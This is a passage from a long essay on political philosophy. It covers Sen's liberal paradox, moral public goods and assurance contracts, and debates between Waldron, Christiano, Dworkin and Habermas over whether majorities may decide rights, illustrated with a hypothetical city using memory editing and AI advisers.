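The economist Julian Blau pointed out in 1975 that Sen's conflict depends on meddlesome preferences, where each person cares more about the other's affairs than about his own. In the general proof, the first person ranks *w* above *x* and *y* above *z*, so his preference about the other person's business is between his top and bottom options, while his preference about his own business is between the two in the middle. The same is true of the second person. If the friends each lost only 0.5 when the other dulled her memory, both would end up at 0.5 after dulling their memories, which is better than 0, and the conflict would disappear.

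Sen thought that the best guarantee of liberty might be for people to come to respect one another's personal choices, which no voting rule can make them do. This is wise, but relying on it abandons the first condition. A right that works only among tolerant people is of little use to the 100, whose neighbours are trying to ban what they do.

A society could instead refuse to count meddlesome preferences, much as Ronald Dworkin wanted governments to ignore external ones. It would then ignore the prude's horror at Lewd reading the book and Lewd's glee at the prude reading it, so their unanimous preference for the prude to read it would no longer count. That seems right for the book but less so for the friends, who each want the other to remember because the memory matters to them both, not out of spite. If society ignores those wishes, it ranks both friends dulling their memories above both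 keeping them, although neither friend agrees.

This reply therefore keeps rights and gives up part of the Pareto principle. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell extended Sen's result to argue that any moral value other than people's welfare, including fairness, conflicts with the Pareto principle, and they took this as a reason to reject such values altogether. Daniel Farber drew the opposite lesson. He argued that the Pareto principle has no deep connection with freedom, because libertarians believe people should get what they choose, whereas the principle gives them what they should have chosen for their own welfare. The friends illustrate the difference, since each chooses to dull her memory and neither welcomes the result.

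Critics have also tried narrowing the rights. Claude Hillinger and Victoria Lapham argued that liberalism makes no general presumption in favour of free choice where one person's choice affects other people's welfare. Sen (1971) replied that this version of liberalism is an "empty box". He is surely right, because a liberal is someone who defends a person's freedom to read a book or wear a dress even when other people, perhaps everybody else, object. If the freedom lapses whenever anyone minds, it adds nothing to the Pareto principle, and the unease of the 900 would end the right to edit memories.

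### Rights as permitted moves

Robert Nozick thought Sen had misdescribed rights. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, he argued that people settle some facts about the world by exercising their rights as they like, and society may then choose among the possibilities that remain. On this view, a right doesn't rank outcomes for society. If Lewd decides to read the book, society doesn't then rank his reading it against his not reading it.

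*Individual Rights Revisited* (Gaertner, Pattanaik and Suzumura, 1992) presents a simple case where Sen's condition fails, and *Conceptions of Individual Rights and Freedom in Welfare Economics* (Pattanaik and Xu, 2006) explains it in detail. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt, and each may choose which to wear. Each outcome is written with the first person's shirt first. From best to worst, the first person ranks the outcomes white–white, blue–blue, white–blue, blue–white. The second person ranks them white–blue, blue–white, white–white, blue–blue.

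Neither knows what the other wants, so each chooses the shirt whose worst result is less bad. For each person, white can at worst bring his third choice, and blue his last, so both wear white. But the second person prefers white–blue to white–white, and the two outcomes differ only in his own shirt. If he has the final say over that pair, Sen's condition rules out white–white, so society has violated his right. This can't be correct, because he chose the white shirt himself. If both had instead chosen the shirt with the best possible result, they would have ended up with white–blue, and nobody would have violated any rights then either.

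The alternative is to describe rights as lists of permitted moves, like the rules of a game. Each person may wear either shirt, nobody may interfere, and any result is acceptable if everyone followed these rules. No contradiction arises, because these rights don't rank outcomes.

Pattanaik and Xu also show what was wrong with Sen's condition. It requires society to reject "nobody reads" whenever "Lewd reads" is possible, however many other options there are. We could instead let Lewd decide between those two outcomes only when no other outcome is possible. The three steps of Sen's proof then become answers to three separate questions and no longer contradict one another. But they don't determine what society should choose when all three outcomes are possible.

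Describing rights differently doesn't help the two friends. Each is still free to dull her memory or keep it, and both still end up at −2 by making permitted moves. Suzumura and Yoshihara (2008) acknowledge in *On Initial Conferment of Individual Rights* that accounts of this kind don't claim to resolve Sen's conflict, and that several natural versions of it return. Deb, Pattanaik and Razzolini (1997), in *Game forms, rights, and the efficiency of social outcomes*, worked out when the rules of such a game bring rights into conflict with the Pareto principle, under different assumptions about how people play.

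The details of the rules can matter a great deal, even when nobody is forced to read and the only difference is who gets first refusal on the book. If Lewd goes first and declines, the prude will leave it unread, which Lewd likes least. So Lewd reads it, though both men would have preferred the prude to read it. If the prude goes first, he reads the book to keep it away from Lewd, an outcome both men prefer to Lewd reading it.

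So somebody has to choose the rules, and Sen replied in 1992 that this choice brings back the original problem. Suzumura and Yoshihara give the example of a smoker and a non-smoker in a train compartment. If the company lets the smoker smoke freely, he smokes and the non-smoker leaves. If it requires him to get the non-smoker's permission, the non-smoker refuses and stays. The passengers and their preferences are the same in both cases. The friends would do better under a rule requiring permission, because if each needed the other's permission to dull her memory, both would refuse it and stay at 0. But if everyone who minded an edit had to give permission, the 900 would have their ban. Suzumura and Yoshihara propose that society first choose its rules by a democratic procedure and that people then act freely within them.

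A list of permitted moves also leaves out motives, as Pattanaik and Xu point out. An employer may dismiss a worker, but not because of the worker's religion. If the city wants to protect people who have edited their memories, it has to prohibit dismissing them for that reason. An AI that enforced the rule would have to judge why the employer acted, though it might be very good at this.

### A million galaxies

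The cases so far involve people who mind what someone else does in private, but respecting everyone's rights can also leave everyone worse off when people agree about what is good. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal for whether we get a good future* (2026) discusses what a million people would do with their property if each owned a distant galaxy. An owner could use her galaxy for something only she values, such as countless simulations of herself, or for an ideal they all share, such as new civilisations full of happy people.

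Suppose a galaxy is worth 1 to its owner if she uses it privately. If she gives it to the shared ideal, it is worth 0.0001 to *every* owner, including her. If all of them use their galaxies privately, each gets 1. If all of them give, each gets 1,000,000 × 0.0001 = 100. But an owner who gives alone loses 1 and gets back 0.0001. This doesn't depend on what the others do. If *k* other owners give, she gets

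1 + 0.0001*k* by keeping her galaxy, and 0.0001(*k* + 1) by giving it.

Keeping it is always better by 0.9999, so everybody keeps it, and everybody gets a hundredth of what they could have had.

This is the conflict Sen described, but with a million people. If every galaxy initially goes to the shared ideal and the owners then take theirs back one at a time, the first owner's payoff rises from 100 to 100.9999, and she has the right to take the galaxy because it is hers. The next owner has the same reason and the same right. Each owner gains by taking her galaxy back, but once all million have done so, everyone's payoff has fallen from 100 to 1.

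The separateness of persons is no reason to object to sharing here, because every owner ends up better off. Refusing to count preferences about other people's property would hide the loss without solving the problem, because it would treat the owners' shared ideal as not their concern.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano calls such ideals moral public goods. An ordinary public good, such as clean air, benefits people whether or not they paid for it. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist, and nobody can stop those who didn't pay from getting what they wanted. Forethought notes that Milton Friedman, a critic of big government, described the idea in 1962, before it had this name. He wrote that the sight of poverty distressed him and that its relief benefited him equally whoever paid for it. He thought people might all be willing to contribute, provided everyone else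 did.

In Forethought's main example, 10 billion people share $100 trillion, or $10,000 each. They care a great deal about a few basic comforts, quite a lot about private projects, and very little about a shared ideal. A dollar spent on a private project gives its owner 0.025 units of value, while a dollar spent on the ideal gives her 0.000000000005. If each person decides alone, she spends $400 on comforts, $9,600 on private projects and nothing on the ideal. If they can all commit to giving together, then for each dollar a person gives, everyone else gives one too, and the resulting $10 billion for the ideal is worth 0.05 units to her. Each person then spends $100 on comforts and $9,900 on the ideal.

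If one person owned everything, she would spend nothing on the ideal, because nobody else would have money to add to hers. So Forethought favours spreading power widely, as most defenders of individual rights do, but it also wants people to be able to act together. Its argument counts against futures where individuals completely control their own resources, and against a patchwork of millions of independent communities that nobody can compel to contribute. This is a serious problem for most designs that put individual rights first.

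The result depends on people's preferences. Many people today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their income to good causes, and they don't give much more when they learn that a charity does far more good per dollar than they had thought. If this continues, people won't spend a larger share on the shared ideal even if it becomes a million times cheaper. With some other preferences, a single ruler would fund the ideal better than many separate owners would, because she would run out of private wants sooner.

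The goals that people share may also be bad or pointless. Forethought mentions punishing wrongdoers excessively and leaving huge regions of space empty as nature reserves. People may also prefer a narrower cause. Suppose a nationalist values a unit spent on her nation at 0.01 and a unit spent on humanity at 0.0001. If she has a billion compatriots who feel the same, she will join them, because acting with them is worth 10 million to her for each unit she gives, while acting with all 10 billion people is worth only 1 million.

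### Could contracts replace a tax?

Governments pay for most public goods today by taxing everyone, including people who don't want them. Contracts seem a better solution, since nobody would have to pay for something she didn't value. The two friends can make one easily, because each knows the deal fails without her. AI could draft contracts for a million owners at almost no cost, explain them to everyone and make sure people kept their word. Forethought's researchers were optimistic about this at first but became sceptical.

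The simplest version is an assurance contract, under which signers contribute only if enough people sign. Suppose it takes effect only if all one million owners sign. Signing is then safe, because a signer keeps her galaxy if anyone else refuses and gets 100 instead of 1 if nobody does. But one person who misreads the contract, or who sincerely doesn't care about the ideal, can block it for everyone.

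People can also hold out on purpose. The last owner's signature is worth 99 to each of the others, so he could demand to keep his own galaxy and receive ten more. Leaving those 11 galaxies out of the scheme would make each of the others only 0.0011 worse off. They would probably agree, but then every owner would want to sign last.

Now suppose the contract needs only 900,000 signatures and, as Forethought assumes, extra signatures add nothing. If it takes effect, a signer gets 90, while someone who didn't sign gets 91 because she still has her galaxy. Her signature matters only if exactly 899,999 others sign, and then it is worth 89 to her. If more sign, it costs her 1. So she should sign only if

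89 × P(exactly 899,999 others sign) ≥ P(900,000 or more others sign).

When the owners decide independently, the number of signatures varies by several hundred by chance, so it is very unlikely to land on any particular number. If they all follow the same strategy and each signs with the probability that makes signing and not signing equally worthwhile, the contract takes effect only about once in a thousand tries. The owners would nearly always miss out on something worth 90 to each because each hoped to save 1. For the contract to succeed 99% of the time, a shared galaxy would have to be worth more than 100 times as much to each owner.

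The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed improving assurance contracts by paying signers a bonus if the contract fails, an idea covered in the Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*. *The Economics of the Asteroid Deflection Problem (Dominant Assurance Contracts)* looks forward to a world where such contracts fund open-source software as well as companies fund proprietary software. The bonus helps when the contract needs everyone, because signers get it if somebody else refuses. But it does little to persuade people who expect the contract to succeed without them, since they would expect no bonus. In the 900,000-signature case, a bonus of 0.01 would raise the chance of success to only about 3%. The rest of the time, the organiser would owe roughly 900,000 people 0.01 each, a total equal to the private value of 9,000 galaxies.

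An AI could remove the guesswork by drawing 900,000 names at random and telling each of those owners that the contract fails without her. If she believes it, signing is clearly worthwhile. But the claim has to be true, and if the AI keeps a reserve list to replace people who refuse, refusing is safe again. If it has no reserve list and has committed never to make a second offer, one eccentric owner who refuses can cost everyone else a fortune. An AI could perhaps keep that commitment where people would give in and renegotiate, but if the contract failed, nobody would be glad that the AI had kept it.

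Tatsuyoshi Saijo and Takehiko Yamato proved in 2010 that certain kinds of one-round voluntary scheme cannot guarantee that everyone will contribute to such a good. Forethought has looked less closely at schemes with several rounds, where people can see who contributed in earlier rounds, so a solution may still exist.

Asking everyone how much they value the ideal and charging them accordingly would give people a reason to lie. If the other owners all give, someone who falsely claims not to care gets 100.9999 instead of 100. An AI that knew people very well might catch her if the city allowed it to inspect their minds. Even that may not be enough if people can edit their minds. An owner could remove her concern for the ideal before anyone offers her a contract, then truthfully say that she doesn't value it. The people who still care would fund it without her, which is what she wanted before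 the edit. If everyone does the same, nobody will fund the ideal or care that it goes unfunded.

The organiser could announce in advance that the contract needs everyone who has *ever* cared about the ideal. Editing away the concern would then make the deal fail, so nobody would have a reason to do it. But this rule requires a reliable history of everyone's values, and owners who expect the announcement will try to edit themselves first. Forethought suspects that this race may have no solution.

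Owners might also give without a contract or a tax. Some philosophers think a person should treat her own choice as evidence about what people who reason like her will choose. On this view, if an owner expects at least 10,000 owners, including herself, to decide as she does, she should give, because 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. Forethought is enthusiastic about this kind of reasoning, mainly as a way to cooperate with beings too far away to contact. The usual objection is that an owner's gift doesn't *cause* anyone else's. Whatever the others do, giving leaves her 0.9999 poorer than keeping her galaxy would, and a city can't count on most of its residents to ignore that loss.

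Forethought concludes that governments with the power to tax are the best method available. In the simplest case, a tax that took every galaxy would raise everyone from 1 to 100, and all one million owners would have reason to vote for it. But Nozick's minimal state couldn't collect it, which seems a real drawback of that design.

But suppose 100,000 of the owners get nothing from the ideal, so the tax leaves each of them worse off by 1. Exempting them would be fairer, and the other 900,000 would still get 90 each, but then everyone would have a reason to claim the exemption. If the city taxes them anyway, the vote will probably be 900,000 to 100,000, the same proportion as for the ban on memory editing. The 900 could even present their ban as a moral public good, since they all want to live in a world where people keep their memories. The Pareto principle supports neither the tax nor the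 ban, because a tenth of the people lose in both cases. Anyone who wants to impose either needs a separate argument that the majority has the authority to do so.

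## Do rights need majority decision to have authority?

Jeremy Waldron holds that a theory of rights needs a separate theory of authority, and he has the best-developed argument that majorities may decide even what rights people have. His argument applies most clearly when both sides of a dispute believe in a right but disagree about what it requires. The ban on memory editing is a poor test of the argument, because many of the 900 may support the ban only out of unease.

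Suppose instead that the city has a charter with a right to mental integrity, and that many residents use persuasive AI advisers. If a resident wants to drink less, her adviser learns which arguments move her and picks the evening, tone and story most likely to persuade her. Of the 1,000 residents, 600 think the right to mental integrity forbids these advisers, because hardly anyone can resist a system that knows them so well. The other 400 think it doesn't, because a person who has heard a persuasive argument still makes her own decision, and choosing an adviser is part of governing one's own mind. Each side thinks the other's policy would violate people's rights.

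### Why Waldron would let the residents vote

Waldron (2006), in *The Core of the Case Against Judicial Review*, assumes a society whose elections, legislature and courts work reasonably well. Most of its people care about rights, and they disagree in good faith about which rights there are and what they require. He says his argument may fail where these assumptions do. It runs roughly as follows:

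1. People who take rights seriously still disagree about them, and a bill of rights doesn't settle their disagreements.
2. On some of these questions they need a common rule anyway.
3. The rule can't be "the vote stands unless it violates rights", because they disagree about whether it does.
4. So they need a procedure that people on both sides can accept as fair.
5. Majority voting gives each person the greatest say she can have if everyone else is to have an equal say.
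6. Giving a few people the final decision denies everyone else that equal say, and nobody has shown that the few are clearly better at identifying rights.
7. So citizens, or the representatives they elect, should decide.

Waldron tests a procedure by imagining a losing citizen who asks, "Why them? Why not me?" If 600 of her neighbours outvoted her, they can reply that she took part and that her vote counted as much as any of theirs. She may ask why the people who agreed with her didn't count for more. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, between two options, only simple majority rule treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and lets a single changed vote break a tie. If a ban on advisers needed 667 of 1,000 votes, 334 opponents could block it, so each opponent would count for about as much as two supporters.

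The second premise, that the residents need a common view, is open to dispute. People don't need a common view about the meaning of *Hamlet*, to use one of Waldron's examples, and the 400 may say that they don't need one about advisers either. But letting each resident decide for herself is the policy the 400 want, and the 600 think it leaves people's rights unprotected. Waldron is right that the residents have to settle whether this is a common matter. It doesn't follow that they should settle it by the same vote as everything else, and a defender of the rights-first view will say that he assumes too much here.

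Waldron's argument is itself based on a right. In *The Constitutional Conception of Democracy*, a chapter of his 1999 book *Law and Disagreement*, he argues that calling someone a bearer of rights expresses confidence in her ability to think responsibly about how her interests relate to other people's, which is the same ability she needs to vote well. It would be odd to trust people with rights and then treat them as predators when they vote on what those rights mean. In *A Right-Based Critique of Constitutional Rights*, he similarly criticizes people who put a right beyond the reach of ordinary legislation for a mixture of "self-assurance and mistrust", since they are sure of their own formulation and assume that later legislators' versions will probably be worse.

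Trusting a resident to make decisions about her own mind is still different from trusting her to make them about her neighbour's. Waldron grants that a vote gives a person power over others, which she may use against their wishes and to their disadvantage, and that people may hold this power only under certain conditions. Much of his dispute with his critics is about what those conditions are.

### Are judges better at this?

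Waldron argues that courts are not much better than legislatures at identifying rights. If they were, he would have to weigh that advantage against the unfairness of excluding everyone else from the decision. When the British House of Commons debated abortion in 1966, members spent about a hundred pages of the official record on the status of the fetus, the situation of pregnant women and the proper role of the law. Even some who lost praised the way the others had listened to them. In *Roe v. Wade*, the US Supreme Court's 1973 abortion decision, only a few paragraphs of a fifty-page opinion address the moral questions directly. Judges worry about whether they have the authority to decide, so they write mostly about texts and precedents. American courts also struck down some 170 labour laws between 1880 and 1935, many of which legislators had passed to protect workers.

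We can't infer much from one excellent debate about how legislatures usually behave, and Waldron partly concedes this when he says that legislators can also act out of panic or repeat slogans. But he makes a good point that judges disagree about rights as much as anyone and settle their disagreements by majority vote, sometimes five to four. A judge has no personal claim to an equal say, so counting judges' votes equally needs some other justification.

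He suspects that a defender would either treat majority voting among judges as a mere technical device for reaching a decision or appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem. According to the theorem, if voters judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and a larger group does better than a smaller one. Nine judges who are each right 60% of the time will reach the right answer by majority about 73% of the time, as will a thousand residents who are each right only 51% of the time.

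This gives the residents less support than it seems to. If each is right 49% of the time, their majority is right only about 26% of the time. The argument also requires their mistakes to be independent, which they won't be if hundreds of residents discuss the charter with the same AI adviser. The problem would be worse in a court made up of 1,000 copies of one AI system, since the copies would mostly give the same opinion.

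### Christiano's public equality

Waldron's losing citizen may accept that the vote was fair and still wonder why fairness should matter so much when the result is unjust. The American philosopher Thomas Christiano gives a fuller answer in *Reply to Critics of The Constitution of Equality* (2011). He argues that justice requires a society to advance its members' interests equally, but that people disagree about what this involves. If the council imposed its own view of equal treatment, those who disagreed would have to trust that it was treating them as equals. Christiano thinks people have a fundamental interest in living under institutions that they can *see* treat them as equals, which he calls public equality.

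Democracy achieves public equality for disagreements about law and policy. A resident who loses a vote by 600 to 400 can see that she had an equal say, even if she thinks the result unjust. For disagreements about how to live, Christiano thinks public equality instead requires freedom of conscience, expression and association, as well as privacy. It also requires a minimum of economic resources.

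The principle that gives a majority its authority also limits that authority. Christiano holds that if a majority knowingly violates the core of liberal or democratic rights, its decision has no democratic authority. Democracy can be valuable in itself and still lose its value under certain conditions. He compares it to pleasure, which people usually value for its own sake, though many would deny that a sadist's pleasure has any value.

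These limits are deliberately narrow, because if public equality covered controversial claims, people could no longer all see that it treats them as equals. A law that took the vote away from the 400 would clearly violate public equality. Banning persuasive advisers probably wouldn't, and neither would permitting them, since reasonable people in the city disagree about which is right.

But the dispute doesn't fit neatly into Christiano's scheme. The 400 can say that choosing an adviser is a decision about how to live, which liberal rights protect from the majority. The 600 can say that an industry that exists to change people's minds affects everybody, including voters, so it is a matter of policy. The scheme works well for religious worship and tax rates, but here the residents would first have to agree on whether the question was about how to live or about policy.

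### An AI that interprets the charter

Suppose the residents give the charter to an AI that interprets it, enforces it and reasons about morality better than any judge. Waldron points out that being wiser does not always give someone the right to decide. A parent on a bus has the right to decide whether to discipline her child, even if another passenger would decide more wisely. But he also says that if one institution were clearly better at determining what rights people have, this would weigh very heavily in its favour. His sixth premise rests partly on the failings of actual courts, and an AI might not share them.

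The residents would need some way to tell that the AI was better. They could check its answers on cases where they all agree, look for inconsistencies and test its factual predictions, but they couldn't grade it on the disputed cases without agreeing on the right answers. Some of the disagreement about advisers is factual. If the AI showed that nearly everyone who uses an adviser can still reject its advice, and rarely regrets having taken it, some of the 600 would probably change sides. Others would still think it wrong to influence people in this way, and better predictions wouldn't show that they were mistaken.

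For Christiano, by contrast, the case for letting judges strike down laws depends mainly on whether they do in fact reliably strike down laws that violate public equality and leave other laws alone. He isn't sure that American courts do. A city could test an AI this way before giving it any power, by giving it thousands of invented laws to review, and the AI might well pass. But the test concerns clear violations, which ordinary people can recognise without much help. Superior moral reasoning would be most useful in the hard cases, where Christiano gives a reviewer no authority to overrule the voters. If the AI permitted the advisers for reasons that no resident could follow, the 600 couldn't see that it had treated them as equals, even if it had.

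An AI interpreter can also hold later generations to an earlier decision. In MacAskill's account of lock-in, the people in power occasionally reload the original AI to check later versions against it. Defenders of constitutions often compare a society that adopts one to a drinker who tells his friends to keep his car keys whatever he says later. Waldron replies that this precaution makes sense against a lapse of judgment but not against a considered change of mind, and that a society consists of many people who disagreed from the start. If the residents came to understand mental integrity differently after fifty years of living with AI advisers, the original AI would flag the new reading as an error, even if it reflected something they had learned.

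The AI might not be impartial either. People sometimes object that a majority deciding about rights is a judge in its own case. Waldron answers that whoever has the final say is always, in a sense, judging whether their own view is acceptable, and that the objection has force only when one faction decides a matter that also concerns others and excludes them from the decision. A company that sold the advisers and also built the charter's interpreter would be such a faction.

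### Who can correct a mistake?

If the residents pass the ban by 600 votes to 400, 101 people must change their minds to repeal it. Waldron does not object to slowing repeal a little, for instance by making it hard to reopen a question of principle soon after a vote. The main worry about voting is that some mistakes change how the voters think. If the residents had mistakenly permitted the advisers, the advisers might then persuade their users that advisers are harmless, and too few people would change their minds to reverse the decision. A mistaken ban is easier to undo, because the people living under it can still think about it as they did before.

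Suppose instead that a court of nine rules, by five to four, that the charter permits the advisers. A later court can reverse the ruling if one judge retires. The residents can amend the charter, but if an amendment needs two thirds of the vote, the 600 are 67 votes short. A citizen who asks why her side needs 667 votes will hear that five judges read the charter differently, which doesn't answer her question about fairness. Hohnerlein (2024), in *Democratic Revisability and the Legitimacy of Constitutional Entrenchments*, argues that constitutional rules are in tension with the idea that new majorities should be able to revise the law, and that the way people adopted these rules doesn't make them more democratic than ordinary laws.

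Courts are better than voters at noticing errors, which is one part of correcting them. A council may not realise that a law will deprive a stroke patient of the adviser that helps her keep to her treatment, but she can tell a court. Waldron respects this argument but thinks it supports only what he calls weak judicial review. British judges, for example, can declare a law incompatible with human rights but cannot strike it down. New Zealand's attorney-general must tell parliament when a bill appears incompatible with human rights.

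Who has the final say over an AI's rulings depends on who may change the AI. If its engineers may, they have the final say, and the residents didn't elect them. If a majority of residents may retrain it whenever they dislike a ruling, the city still has majority rule. If nobody may change it, an error could last as long as the AI does.

An AI that only reported possible violations would avoid most of these problems. It could examine every law, listen to every complaint and leave the decision to the residents. The 600 might point out, with some justification, that an AI that explains to voters what their rights are is also a persuasive adviser.

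### When a majority doesn't treat everyone as a member

Ronald Dworkin, who held that rights trump the general good, denied that a majority has authority simply because it is larger. According to Waldron, Dworkin argued in *Freedom's Law* (1996) that a majority can bind a person only if she is a real member of the community. This requires that she have a vote, but also that the others take her interests seriously and not dictate her fundamental ethical convictions. To show why a vote is not enough, Waldron gives the example of terrorists who decide someone's fate by majority and let him vote.

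Dworkin concluded that when judges correctly strike down a law that denied people a condition of membership in the community, democracy loses nothing and the community becomes more democratic. If the judges make a mistake, that is no worse than a legislature making the same mistake. He therefore thought a society should give questions about the conditions of membership to whichever institution is most likely to answer them correctly.

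Waldron asks us to imagine that the Queen, tired of endless argument about electoral reform, imposes a new voting system on Britain that really is more democratic than the old one. He argues that something has still gone wrong, because the decision belonged to the people. New Zealanders, by contrast, settled a similar question themselves in two referendums. Waldron's objection seems right, and it applies equally to an AI that imposed the correct reading of the charter.

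He also distinguishes two versions of Dworkin's condition. The first requires people to act on the *correct* view of one another's rights, which no society has ever done. The second requires them to take one another's rights seriously and try in good faith to work out what those rights are. The 600 and the 400 can both meet this second requirement, so Dworkin's condition gives the losers no reason to reject the vote.

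When people disagree deeply about rights, they can't use Dworkin's advice to choose an institution. The 400 think a ban would dictate how people form their convictions, and the 600 think the advisers already do so. Each side would recommend the judge, or the AI, most likely to agree with it. But they can still apply his condition when a majority's contempt for a minority is plain. If most residents regarded memory editors as scarcely human, the majority's decision would have very little authority over the 100. Waldron adds that such contempt would taint the courts too, since judges come from the same society.

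### Rights that are part of democracy

The American political theorist Corey Brettschneider also thinks that some rights belong to democracy itself. In *Judicial Review and Democratic Authority* (2011), he argues that people value majority decision because it respects them as free and equal citizens. A majority that attacks free and equal citizenship undermines the reason for obeying its decisions, and a court may then be right to overrule it.

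Unlike Dworkin, he thinks democracy loses something even when the court is right. Someone who misses coffee with a friend to help at an accident has done the right thing but still owes her friend an apology. Similarly, a law that judges rightly strike down keeps some authority because people made it democratically. It would have been better if the legislature had repealed it, since citizens or their representatives would then have endorsed the right themselves.

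Christiano objects that Brettschneider's view gives unjust laws too much weight. Suppose a legislature bars one innocent citizen from voting in an election or two. If every democratic decision has some authority, one person's missing vote seems too small to outweigh it, yet a court should obviously strike the law down. The example is convincing, but it involves a clear violation. Where the harm to rights is slight or doubtful, Brettschneider's view is more helpful because it gives a court a reason to leave the law in place.

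Neither of them settles the city's dispute over the advisers, because both sides can appeal to what democracy requires. The 600 can argue that citizens can't govern themselves if AI systems steer their opinions, and the 400 can argue that they can't if the council decides whose arguments they may hear. People who disagree deeply can still agree that a few rights, such as the right to vote and to criticise the government, are part of democracy, because people on nearly every side need those rights to carry on the argument. As the list gets longer, it increasingly reflects one party's programme.

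A short list may leave out much of what matters to people. The political philosopher Cécile Fabre objects that those who would constitutionally protect only the rights intrinsic to democracy give no convincing argument for putting democracy above other values. The right to dull the memory of a car accident would probably not be on the list, and the 100 may fairly ask why their control over their own minds should depend on its usefulness to voters.

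### People who always lose

An equal vote is worth less to someone who never wins. Suppose the city holds ten votes, and each splits 600 to 400. If the sides are drawn at random each time, a resident has about one chance in 10,000 of losing all ten. If the same 400 people always vote together, they lose all ten. The tallies are the same in both cases, but in the second the 400 could stop voting without changing any result.

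Waldron thinks people are too quick to call this tyranny. He distinguishes those who lose a vote from those whose rights the vote concerns. In the dispute over advisers, some people who use one will vote for the ban, and some who would never use one will vote against it. Outvoting a resident doesn't by itself violate her rights, and she may have been wrong about what they are. He thinks the real danger arises when the people who lose are also the people whose rights are at stake, as when white legislators vote for white privilege over the opposition of black legislators.

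By this standard, the ban on memory editing is much more worrying than the ban on advisers, because the 100 who lose the vote are the people who want the edits. Waldron would also ask whether they are isolated, meaning they share too few interests with others to form alliances. If they often win votes on schools and housing, they are ordinary losers on one issue. He does not think every group that always loses deserves special protection, citing Bolsheviks in the United States as an example. But where prejudice keeps a group isolated, he accepts that his argument against judicial review fails. Christiano goes further and holds that creating persistent minorities weakens a democracy's authority, according to the University of Arizona's summary of *The Constitution of Equality*.

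Deep disagreement about rights does little to weaken this objection, because residents who can't agree on what mental integrity means can still count who loses votes and how often. Repeated losses don't prove injustice, but they give the city a reason to look more closely, or to change its voting system so that the same people don't lose every time.

Taking the decision away from the majority may not help the minority. Waldron points out that this depends on whether the judges share the majority's prejudice, and that no institution can do much for a minority whose rights nobody else supports. An AI trained on the city's own records could learn the same prejudice. An AI trained elsewhere might not, but its rulings would resemble those of the British Privy Council when it decided cases for New Zealand. Waldron calls that kind of arrangement neo-colonial, though a minority that had lost every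 vote for thirty years might not mind it.

### Who votes on who may vote?

A majority can't give itself authority by voting. If only men have the vote, a majority of men has no right to decide for everyone whether women should have it. Residents also can't settle by majority vote whether majorities should rule, because someone who doubts that they should has no reason to accept the result. The city faced the same problem over whether to count each copy of a resident separately or have the copies divide the original's share.

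Waldron accepts much of this. He says that in such cases no one has the right to decide, neither the men nor a monarch nor a court, and that people can only use some familiar procedure and hope that a legitimate one emerges. Christiano pressed the objection further in an earlier article, arguing that if people disagree about procedures as much as they do about rights, they will need another procedure to settle that disagreement, and so on without end. Waldron replies that people have to design a procedure anyway, so they can't avoid asking what would make it fair.

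This explains why people must face the question, but not why the majority's answer should bind anyone. At some point Waldron has to rely on the claim that each person is entitled to take part on equal terms, and that claim can't get its authority from a vote. So at least one right doesn't need majority decision to have authority. This holds however deeply people disagree, because the more they disagree about, the harder the regress is to stop. The argument refutes the view that *all* rights come from majority decision, which Waldron never held. It doesn't show that anyone has a right to an AI adviser or to edit her memories.

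Another of Waldron's observations about these cases could help the city. Suppose some people think a certain right is a condition of any valid vote, and others disagree. If the residents lack that right when they vote, the first group has reason to doubt the result whichever way it goes, even if the vote introduces the right. If they already have the right and vote to abolish it, the first group can't complain about that vote, though it may distrust all later ones.

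The 600 think nobody can vote freely while a persuasive adviser is trying to influence them, so the city could switch off the advisers for a month before the vote. If the 600 then lost, they would have lost under conditions they regard as fair. The 400 might object that some residents rely on their advisers to understand the question at all. Their case for refusing the pause would be stronger if the city offered those residents no other way to hear the arguments.

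## Does legitimacy require agreement reached by deliberation?

Switching off the advisers for a month would remove one influence on the voters, but it wouldn't require them to deliberate. A resident could stay at home and then vote for whatever she wanted before. Deliberative democrats think a vote like that has little authority over the losers. They believe a decision can bind people who dislike it only if it comes out of public reasoning in which those people could take part.

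### A rule that everyone affected could accept

Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher who died in March 2026, wrote about public argument for most of his career. *Habermas's Case for Democracy* follows the subject from his first book, in 1962, to *Between Facts and Norms* thirty years later. According to his discourse principle, as Habermas (1998) states it, a norm can claim validity only if everyone it affects could agree to it as participants in a "practical discourse", a discussion about what to do in which only the reasons count.

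Kant assumed that one person could do a similar test alone, by imagining herself in everyone else's position. Habermas thinks this works only where people lead much the same lives. Someone among the 900 who has never had an unbearable memory will probably imagine having one badly, so she needs to hear from people who have had one.

Applied strictly, the principle would let a single resident block any rule. For legislation, Habermas requires only that a law *could* win every citizen's assent in a discussion that follows legal rules. He accepts majority votes as pauses in an argument, which the losing side can later reopen.

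He also denies that either individual rights or popular self-government comes first. He calls a person's freedom to live as she likes within the law private autonomy, and citizens' freedom to make the law together public autonomy. His argument that each presupposes the other runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens govern themselves through law, which controls what people do but leaves their motives alone. So law already treats each person as having some freedom that she needn't justify to others.
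2. Citizens need this freedom to use their political rights independently. A tenant whose landlord can evict her for her opinions won't say much at a public meeting.
3. But nobody can work out in advance exactly what private freedom covers, and if an expert or a king settled it for everyone, people would be living under rights they had no part in making.
4. So citizens need private rights in order to govern themselves, and they need to govern themselves in order to give those rights their content.

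Habermas gives the example of laws to protect women at work. Rules about pregnancy and maternity were supposed to help women, but they gave employers a reason to hire men. Officials had decided for women which differences between the sexes mattered, and he thinks only a public debate in which women spoke for themselves could correct this.

In the city, the 900 can't abolish private freedom altogether, because doing so would destroy a condition of their own self-government. Habermas also includes a right to the greatest possible measure of equal liberty, so the 900 must give reasons for a ban, but the residents still decide whether those reasons are good enough. He is probably right that rights and self-government need each other, but they can still conflict, and his argument doesn't settle which should give way over memory editing.

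### Cohen's ideal discussion

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, asked what a discussion would have to be like for its results to bind everyone. He answered that a democratic decision is legitimate exactly when people could have reached it by "free and reasoned agreement among equals", and described an ideal procedure with four conditions:

- It is *free*. The participants regard themselves as bound only by the results of the discussion and by what the discussion requires, and not by some earlier authority such as a scripture.
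- It is *reasoned*. Proposals succeed or fail because of the reasons for them, and not because of who makes them.
- The participants are *equal*. Anyone able to deliberate may make proposals and criticise them, and differences in power and wealth don't affect her chances of doing so.
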